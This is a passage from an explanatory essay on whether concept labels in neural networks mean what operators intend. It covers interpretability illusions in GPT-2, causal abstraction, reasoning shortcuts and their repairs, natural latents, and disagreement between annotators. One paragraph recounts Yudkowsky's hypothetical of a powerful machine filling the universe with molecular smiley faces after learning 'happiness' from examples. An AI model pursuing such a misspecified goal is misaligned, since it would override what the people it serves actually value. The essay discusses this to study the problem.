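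The first unit tracks the input but doesn't affect the output, so it is disconnected. The second could change the output but is always 0, so it is dormant. The third alone normally determines the output. Now take the direction halfway between the first two units, $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. Run the network on an input of 1, but replace the value along $v$ with its value for an input of 5. The hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is the same output the network gives for an input of 5, even though $v$ doesn't involve the third unit.

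In a car, the disconnected unit might activate for pedestrians without affecting anything, while the dormant unit could work the brakes but never activates. A direction combining the two would track pedestrians, and changing it would stop the car. But the car's ordinary braking would depend on something else, which might respond to crossings.

Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, using the task with Mary and John. An automatic search found a direction for the position of the names in a layer that, according to earlier work, contributes little to the task. At least three quarters of the dimensions in that layer can't affect anything later, so many directions there could be disconnected. The researchers measured how much of the model's preference for the right name each swap removed. A figure above 100% means the model came to prefer the wrong name on average,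 as the label predicts.

| What they swapped | Preference removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the model's main stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The main stream, or residual stream, is the running total to which every layer adds its output. The direction found there kept most of its effect without its disconnected part, and Makelov and colleagues accept that the model really uses it. The other direction, found inside a layer, lost most of its effect. When they replaced the layer's weights with random numbers, they found a direction in it with an even stronger effect, which is good evidence that such directions don't depend on anything the layer has learned. They recommend searching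 in the main stream, and checking how a direction takes part in the computation as well as whether swapping it works.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed the search method, responded in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They reject the word "illusion" and regard these directions as real facts about the network. They also point out that the test can reject the right answer. In the tiny network, removing the disconnected part from the direction of the third unit reduces the output of the same swap from 5 to 1.8. This happens because lowering the second unit by 1 while raising the third by 2 doesn't affect the output, and the third unit's direction lies partly along that combination.

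The same calculation for the misleading direction gives 2.6, so that direction does better on the test than the correct one. If the remaining part is first stretched to length 1, as swapping along a direction normally requires, both swaps give 5 and the test can't distinguish them. So Wu and colleagues are right that this test isn't reliable by itself, although it did separate the two directions in GPT-2.

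Wu and colleagues also object that the direction in the layer changed only 4.2% of the answers, which they count as a failure to find anything. The other measure, the share of the model's preference removed, can be large even when the answer stays the same. If a model gives the right name a probability of 0.505 and the swap lowers this to 0.5025, half the preference has gone but the answer hasn't changed. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several parts of the model contribute to the answer, so one part is important if swapping it consistently removes nearly half the preference. They had also found misleading directions in a second task, which changed a model's completion of "The Eiffel Tower is in" to "Rome". Wu and colleagues reply that each of those directions was learned from a single pair of facts and probably only returns the other sentence's answer.

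Both papers accept that a network can have more than one description. The tiny network's hidden units can be rotated so that the misleading direction becomes the one that carries the signal. Makelov and colleagues respond that doing this in a real model would mix parts that do different jobs. The disagreement matters less to an operator who only wants to control the model, since activating a dormant direction can still change its behaviour. If she wants the label to explain what the model does when nobody intervenes, Makelov and colleagues' position is the better one to adopt.

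### Matching any algorithm to any network

The problem becomes much worse when the search isn't limited to single directions. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines causal abstraction, a general method for showing that a network carries out a particular algorithm. The researcher writes down an algorithm with named variables, such as "pedestrian present", and looks for a reversible map $\phi$ that turns a layer's activations into new variables. She assigns some of these new variables to each variable in the algorithm. To test the match, she picks one algorithm variable and replaces the values of its assigned variables with their values from another input. She then converts the result back into activations with $\phi^{-1}$ and runs the rest of the network. She makes the corresponding swap in the algorithm and checks whether the two outputs agree.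 The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps on which they agree.

Sutter and colleagues proved that if $\phi$ can be any reversible map, a perfect match always exists between a network and any algorithm for the same task, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as strings of text can.
- Every layer's activations still distinguish every input from every other.
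- Every layer has some activations that would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and units, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The map works roughly like an enormous lookup table. The activations still identify the inputs, so the map can be built to turn each swap into activations that produce the algorithm's answer. The names then describe the map more than the network. Putnam's reshuffled language similarly kept all the right results through a convenient assignment of meanings.

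The theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could find such a map from limited data, or that it would work on new inputs, but the experiments suggest that this is often possible in practice. Sutter and colleagues again used the task with two names, with an algorithm that has one variable for the order of the names. With a flexible map, they matched this algorithm perfectly to untrained language models, whose weights were random. It also matched small trained models that couldn't do the task. In a simpler task, the network is given two pairs of objects, and the correct answer is yes if the objects are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. Here a flexible map reached over 80% on an untrained network. But it scored only about 50% for an algorithm whose variable was a copy of the first object, probably because the map wasn't flexible enough.

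Restricting the map $\phi$ makes the test more informative. If $\phi$ must be linear, it can rotate the activations but can't compute anything complicated from them. In the largest language model tested, linear maps came close to a perfect match only after full training, and the match improved roughly as the model got better at the task. A linear match is therefore evidence about what the network learned. A stricter rule also forbids rotation, so the map can use only the network's own units.

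Anyone who claims that a label is correct has to justify the restriction on which maps are allowed, and the test results can't be used to justify it. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linear maps. Researchers use them because they believe that networks usually store concepts as directions, but there is increasing evidence that some concepts are not stored this way. Allowing only linear maps may therefore miss a feature that the network uses, but a complicated map may itself create the feature. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose between these risks, and they note that the older debate about how powerful a probe should be was never resolved either.

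The problem is smallest for a concept bottleneck, because the operator assigns each name to a unit before training starts. No one has to search for a map, so a successful intervention can't be a result of the search. Someone who looks for a feature after training can fit the same kind of map to an untrained copy of the network and count only how much better the map does on the trained network, much as Hewitt and Liang did with random tags. In the task with two names, the most flexible maps would show no improvement.

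## How much labelling, and whose, fixes the meaning

Naming units before training helps only if training then gives each unit the right content. The surest way to do this is to annotate every concept in every frame, which few operators can afford. All four views of what fixes a label's meaning accept that extra information narrows the possibilities, but they differ on how much is needed. People who think that rules fix the meaning hope to need little else, while those who think that a label has to track its concept need examples of the concept without its correlates and of the correlates without the concept. In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) systematically analysed possible remedies for reasoning shortcuts and concluded that the shortcuts are hard to deal with.

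### What each repair rules out

With only pedestrians and red lights as concepts, 27 assignments of meanings fit the car's correct actions, and 26 of them are wrong. Recounting after each repair gives a rough idea of how much that repair helps.

| What the operator adds to the stopping rule | Assignments that still fit |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 27 |
| Annotations for frames with only a pedestrian | 9 |
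| The same, and for frames with only a red light | 3 |
| The same, and for frames with both | 1 |
| A penalty for reporting two different situations in the same way | 6 |
| The correct actions for an ambulance in an emergency | 4 |
| A separate input for each unit | 1 |

Concept supervision (the first few rows of the table) can remove every wrong assignment, but in the worst case it requires annotations for every combination of concepts. A flexible enough network can fit the annotated combinations and still be wrong about the others. After two rounds of annotation, for example, the car's network could still report only a red light when both concepts are present. The concepts in the full driving dataset allow over two million combinations, and most of them will never appear in a photograph.

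The penalty in the fifth row is usually based on reconstruction. A second network has to redraw the input from the reported concepts, which it can't do if pedestrians and red lights produce the same report. This rules out the merged model but not the swapped one, because a consistent swap loses no information. Reconstruction also permits the network that reads 2, 3, 4 and 5 as 4, 1, 3 and 6, since the four readings are different. Marconato and colleagues consider reconstruction impractical for street scenes, where the network would have to separate each pedestrian from the background before redrawing anything. Contrastive learning is easier to run and has a similar effect. It trains the network to report the same concepts for slightly altered copies of an image and different concepts for different images, though nobody has proved that it reduces the number of shortcuts.

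Training on a second task with the same concepts helps if the task treats them differently, as the ambulance's rule does. A network that gets both vehicles' actions right has a "pedestrian" unit that is correct in every frame. Its "red light" unit can still be wrong when a pedestrian is in the road, because the light then doesn't affect either vehicle's action.

The choice of second task matters. Suppose a network learns to read digits from the sums 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. Sixty readings of the four digits fit these sums, and 15 still fit if the network must also say whether the first digit in each sum is larger than the second. Marconato and colleagues suggest asking for the product instead of the comparison and say that only the correct reading then fits. However, swapping 4 with 5, or 2 with 3, changes neither the sums nor the products, so four readings fit. Adding the comparison as well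 leaves only the correct one. Each task needs its own answers for training, and there is no general method for finding a good set of tasks.

An operator can also change the rules. Takemura and colleagues trace shortcuts to symmetries in the rules, and a well-chosen extra rule breaks one of these symmetries. For the car, Marconato and colleagues propose adding a rule that red and green lights never appear together. The model can then no longer treat a pedestrian at a green light as a red light, as long as its "green light" unit is on. But the stopping rule doesn't fix the meaning of "green light" either. With all three units, the extra rule reduces the number of assignments that fit from 186,624 to 1,024, which still leaves plenty of ambiguity. This repair isn't available in arithmetic, because changing the rule of addition would change the task.

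Separate processing does very well in the table, but that result depends on a large part of the problem already being solved. If the "pedestrian" unit receives only the part of the frame where a pedestrian would be, it can't respond to traffic lights. Digits arrive as separate images, so separating them is easy. In a street scene, the operator needs boxes around the objects, either from annotators or from another network that makes its own mistakes, and she has to know which box goes to which unit. If she feeds unnamed boxes to a single classifier, it can still label every pedestrian a red light.

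### One example per concept

Prototypes are an attempt to get the benefit of concept supervision from very few annotations. The method in *Right for the Right Reasons* has a network turn each input into a list of numbers $z$, which we can think of as a position in space. The prototype of a concept, $m_c$, is the average position of its annotated examples. A new input probably belongs to the concept whose prototype is nearest:

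$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{\exp\left(-\lVert z - m_c \rVert^2\right)}{\sum_{c'} \exp\left(-\lVert z - m_{c'} \rVert^2\right)}$$

If the squared distances to two concepts' prototypes are 1 and 3, the nearer concept gets a probability of about 0.88. Training then adjusts the positions so that the answers follow the rules. In an ordinary network, the correction for an unannotated image depends only on how badly the answer broke the rules. With prototypes, it also depends on which annotated examples the image resembles. In the paper's example, a picture of a dog lies near the "dog" prototype and far from the "shark" prototype. The size of the correction is about 2.0 through "dog" and 0.0005 through "shark", whereas both would be about 1.0 in an ordinary network.

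The main experiments used one randomly chosen annotated image for each concept. In MNIST-EvenOdd, a model must add handwritten digits but sees only some of the possible pairs. In Kand-Logic, it must decide whether coloured shapes form a certain pattern. The researchers scored the concepts by F1, which is high only if a unit finds most cases of its concept with few false alarms. With DeepProbLog, a neuro-symbolic system that adds up probabilities as the driving model does, F1 rose from 4% to 96% on MNIST-EvenOdd and from 25% to 94% on Kand-Logic.

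To compare the methods fairly, the researchers also trained ordinary networks on the same annotated images, plus more than 150 altered copies, before introducing the rules. These networks reached 91% on Kand-Logic, so nearly all of the improvement there came from having the examples. On MNIST-EvenOdd, the prototypes themselves made a large difference. The table gives concept F1 on that task for three systems.

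| Repair | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 4% | 5% |
| Reconstruction | 7% | 1% | 5% |
| Entropy (a reward for spreading predictions over the concepts) | 1% | 1% | 55% |
| Annotating every 4 and every 9 | 1% | 22% | 12% |
| Entropy and those annotations | 96% | 31% | 98% |
| All three repairs together | 98% | 35% | 95% |
| One example per digit and altered copies | 55% | 42% | 39% |
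| One example per digit and prototypes | 96% | 98% | 95% |

In DeepProbLog, neither annotations for two digits nor entropy helped alone, but together they worked as well as prototypes. The annotations presumably fixed part of the assignment, while entropy stopped the network from ignoring the other digits. Only prototypes worked in all three systems, but they depend heavily on having an example of every concept. On Kand-Logic, DeepProbLog's F1 fell from 94% to 65% when one concept had no example and to 42% when two had none.

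So few examples can be enough only because the method assumes that inputs cluster by concept. Every 7, for example, has to end up nearer to one particular prototype than to any other, however it is written. One labelled example is then enough to name each cluster. Under this assumption, the paper proves that labelling one example per concept leaves no more shortcuts than labelling every occurrence of the concept.

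Real driving images gave much worse results. The researchers annotated 126 frames of BDD-OIA with all 21 concepts, which is 2,646 marks, or less than 1% of a full set. F1 rose from 8% to 16%, with a spread of about 15 points between runs. A separate measure of how far the model merges different concepts fell from 82% to 35%, so the model had mostly stopped merging concepts without learning the right ones. An F1 of 16% is still low, though it isn't directly comparable with the 34% that *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* reported for DeepProbLog on the same dataset in its own set-up.

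One likely reason is that this dataset breaks the assumption that similar images share concept annotations. Two very similar crowded crossings can have opposite "pedestrian" annotations, depending on whether a red light was already stopping the car. Grouping similar images cannot reproduce those annotations. Street scenes also contain many things at once, so a network may find it easier to group frames by weather or type of road than by whether somebody is in the way. Prototypes did have one clear advantage. As the researchers added frames without concept annotations, an ordinary network trained on the same 126 frames got steadily worse at predicting the concepts, while the prototype model stayed about the same.

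### Making the model report its uncertainty

An operator who can't remove the remaining ambiguity may still want to know which labels it affects. She can't learn this from an ordinary neuro-symbolic model, because training usually settles on one of the assignments that fit, and the model then predicts its concepts with high confidence. *BEARS* trains several concept extractors instead of one. Training rewards each extractor for giving correct answers, for disagreeing with the earlier extractors about the concepts, and for being uncertain. The extractors can disagree about a concept without getting answers wrong only if the rules and the data don't fix that concept, and the average of their predictions then shows the disagreement.

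For example, suppose that one extractor labels every pedestrian a red light and another labels every red light a pedestrian. When a pedestrian steps out, averaging the two extractors gives a probability of 0.5 to "only a red light" and 0.5 to "only a pedestrian". Both mean "stop", so the car is certain to stop. But this requires the model to store a probability for each combination of concepts. If it stored only a probability of 0.5 for each unit and treated the units as independent, its probability of stopping would be 1 − (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.75. Most neuro-symbolic models treat their units as independent, and Marconato and colleagues cite a proof that for most rules this prevents a model from expressing the ambiguity.

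The experiments measured calibration error, roughly the gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right. On a task with sums of the digits 0 to 4, BEARS reduced the error for DeepProbLog's concepts from 69% to 37%. On BDD-OIA, it reduced the error from 84% to 58% for all concepts jointly, and from 75% to 14% for the concepts used to decide whether to go forward or stop. The best of the other methods reached 68% and 26%.

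A model can improve its calibration by being less confident about everything, so it matters which concepts it is unsure about. In the digit task, BEARS stayed confident about 0 and became unsure about the other digits. According to the paper, 0 is the only digit the sums determine. If the sums were the four that Takemura and Inoue used, they also determine 1, and BEARS didn't need to be unsure about it.

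BEARS can also reduce the amount of annotation by choosing which examples to send to a person. On a task with coloured shapes, the researchers started with ten annotated red squares, then requested annotations where the model's predictions were least certain. After 50 requests, the model identified more than 90% of the concepts correctly. Accuracy levelled off at about 75% when examples were chosen at random or by the confidence of an ordinary DeepProbLog model. Training time grows in proportion to the number of extractors, but five to ten were enough. A later method, NeSyDM, uses a single model that fills in the concepts step by step, and matched or improved on BEARS.

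The extractors can all agree on a label that is wrong. If pedestrians and crossings appear together in every training frame, all the extractors may learn to detect crossings instead of pedestrians. They are supposed to disagree, but the training objective only requires different outputs, and two crossing detectors with their labels swapped would satisfy it. An operator should distrust any concept on which the extractors disagree, without assuming that the rest are correctly labelled.

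### Whether the world supplies the concepts

The clustering assumption is a modest version of a much broader idea, that the world contains few natural candidates for what a word could mean. If that is true, a few examples are enough to choose between them. If there are 1,000 candidates for "pedestrian" and each well-chosen annotated picture rules out half of those left, about ten pictures would identify the right one. But if any way of dividing pictures into two groups were a candidate, annotating 19 out of 20 pictures would not determine the label of the last one.

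The alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell have tried to define such candidates mathematically. In *Natural Latents: The Math* (2023), they consider parts of the world, such as $X_1$ and $X_2$, and a hidden variable $\Lambda$ that explains what the parts have in common. In the exact case, $\Lambda$ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

$$X_1 \perp X_2 \mid \Lambda \qquad\text{and}\qquad H(\Lambda \mid X_1) = H(\Lambda \mid X_2) = 0$$

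The first condition, mediation, holds when one part gives us no further information about the other once we know $\Lambda$. The second, redundancy, holds when we can work out $\Lambda$ from either part alone. The bias of a loaded die nearly meets both conditions for two long series of throws. We can estimate the bias quite accurately from either series, and once we know it, the first series doesn't help us predict the second.

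These conditions matter for labels because they let us compare two minds, or a person and a network, that use different internal variables. Suppose that both make the same predictions about $X_1$ and $X_2$. The person's concept $\Lambda$ is a natural latent, and the network has some variable $\Lambda'$ that satisfies mediation. By redundancy, $\Lambda$ is a function of $X_1$ and also a function of $X_2$. Given $\Lambda'$, the two parts are independent, so $\Lambda$ must be independent of itself. That is possible only if it has no uncertainty left, and therefore

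$$H(\Lambda \mid \Lambda') = 0.$$

So the network's variable determines the person's concept. If the network's variable is also a natural latent, each determines the other, and they differ only in how they encode the same information. An operator would then have good reason to expect to find her concept in the network.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove versions of the theorem for conditions that hold only approximately, as they always do in practice. But the theorem requires both sides to make the same predictions, and in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) they showed that the guarantee can fail when the predictions differ very slightly. The theorem also establishes only that some function connects the two variables, not that the function is simple. The work on causal abstraction showed that a match means little when the map between network and concept can be anything.

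A label such as "pedestrian" also fits the definition imperfectly. Two photographs of the same woman share her coat and height, so knowing only that she is a pedestrian does not make them independent. The definition fits better when the parts are many different pedestrians and the variable is what pedestrians in general are like. This supports the hope that pedestrians form a cluster that both people and networks will find, but it doesn't determine whether the cluster includes someone pushing a bicycle.

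Yudkowsky had argued against relying on such clusters in *Magical Categories* (2008). He was criticising a proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard that machines learn to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and then take this happiness as their goal. Yudkowsky objected that a very powerful machine might fill the universe with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard replied that a machine that intelligent would not mistake the smiley faces for people. But the machine could do this without making that mistake. If its training examples were all smiling or unhappy people, "has the shape of a smile" fits them as well as "is happy" does.

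So far this is the problem of correlates again, and more varied examples would help. Yudkowsky adds that people draw the boundaries of some concepts according to what they care about. A drug might make people smile and say they are content but leave them indifferent to their children. Whether to call them happy depends on what we think is worth having in a life, so two people who agree about every physical and psychological fact may still disagree about it. A learner that picks the simplest way to divide up the facts won't necessarily draw the line where we would.

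Each argument seems right about some labels. Pedestrians were a distinct category before anyone trained a network to detect them, and few cases are disputed. "Happy", "harmful" and "fair" probably have a natural core too, since people learn these words from a limited number of examples. But the core does not settle their disputed cases, which are often the ones an operator cares about most. For such labels, a few prototypes would only identify the cluster the operator started from.

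### Annotations made by machines

When annotations are scarce, many developers now get them from a foundation model, a large network trained on very broad data. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, compared such annotations with expert ones on three sets of images. They used three models that connect images with text: CLIP, which scores how well a picture matches a phrase; Grounding DINO, which draws a box around whatever a phrase describes; and LLaVA, which answers questions about a picture. Precision is the share of a model's marks that were right, and recall is the share of the experts' marks that the model also made. Both are averaged over the concepts here.

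| Images | CLIP: precision, recall | Grounding DINO: precision, recall | LLaVA: precision, recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D (computer-drawn scenes, 42 concepts) | 32%, 30% | 18%, 64% | 13%, 13% |
| CelebA (celebrity faces, 39 concepts) | 58%, 65% | 56%, 54% | 69%, 67% |
| CUB (birds, 112 concepts) | 53%, 58% | 97%, 90% | 92%, 66% |

The models did worst on the simplest pictures, which were drawings of coloured blocks. Debole and colleagues suspect that these were too unlike the photographs the models had learned from, since the models surely knew the words for colours and shapes. The models annotated birds much better. All three models were small even by 2025 standards, and the researchers noted that larger ones might do better but would cost more to run. The table is therefore a poor guide to what the best current models can do. It does show that a model's success on one kind of image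 is weak evidence of its success on another, so an operator would need some expert annotations of her own images to find out how well a model labels them.

Debole and colleagues then trained concept bottlenecks on both kinds of annotation. On the faces, the task was to predict whether the dataset listed a person as male or female, and every bottleneck scored at least 95%. The one trained on expert annotations had a concept score of 0.75, while those trained on machine annotations scored between 0.32 and 0.51, so high accuracy on the task was again no evidence of good concepts. The paper calls the concept score an AUC, but an AUC of 0.32 would mean that the units systematically ranked images backwards, which seems unlikely. The order of the models is probably more reliable than the numbers.

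The paper's abstract says that concept accuracy and concept quality are not strongly correlated, but its results support this only for leakage. On the faces, the model with the second most accurate concepts had the highest leakage score, 0.99, and on the birds the most accurate model leaked the most. The researchers also measured how far each unit kept to a single concept, and how far the relations among units departed from those among the true concepts. Within each dataset, more accurate models almost always did better on both of these measures. Better annotations therefore probably make units more distinct, but an operator can't use concept accuracy to judge how much other information a unit carries.

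### Disagreement between people

Debole and colleagues treated the human annotations as the gold standard, but those annotations are also judgements. The concepts for the celebrity faces include "young" and "big lips", and neither has an objective cutoff. One annotator may stop calling people young at 35 and another at 45, and both are using the word correctly. A unit trained on both annotators' labels will learn some compromise between them.

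Researchers have usually treated such differences as noise to average away. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) tested this in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* by asking many people whether one sentence followed from another. The disagreements often persisted when they collected more ratings and gave people more context. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap and colleagues (2022) found that more conservative annotators were less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic and more likely to rate African American English as toxic. A unit labelled "toxic" would therefore mean different things depending on whom the developer had hired, even if every annotator worked carefully.

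Taking a majority vote hides differences between the annotators' concept and the operator's. Suppose 60% of people would call someone sitting on the kerb a pedestrian, but the car's operator would not. With three annotators, the majority says "pedestrian" about 65% of the time, and with 101 annotators it does so about 98% of the time. Adding annotators makes the labels more consistent, but it brings them closer to the crowd's concept rather than the operator's.

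For a pedestrian detector, she can deal with this fairly easily by keeping the individual marks instead of only the majority, looking at the frames that divided the annotators, and deciding those herself according to what the car should do. If the car should give way to people sitting on the kerb, they count as pedestrians, whatever most people would call them. With a label such as "toxic", the people who write and read the messages may have as good a claim as the operator to say what the word covers. Someone has to choose between their concepts before collecting the annotations, and using more annotators doesn't remove the need to choose.
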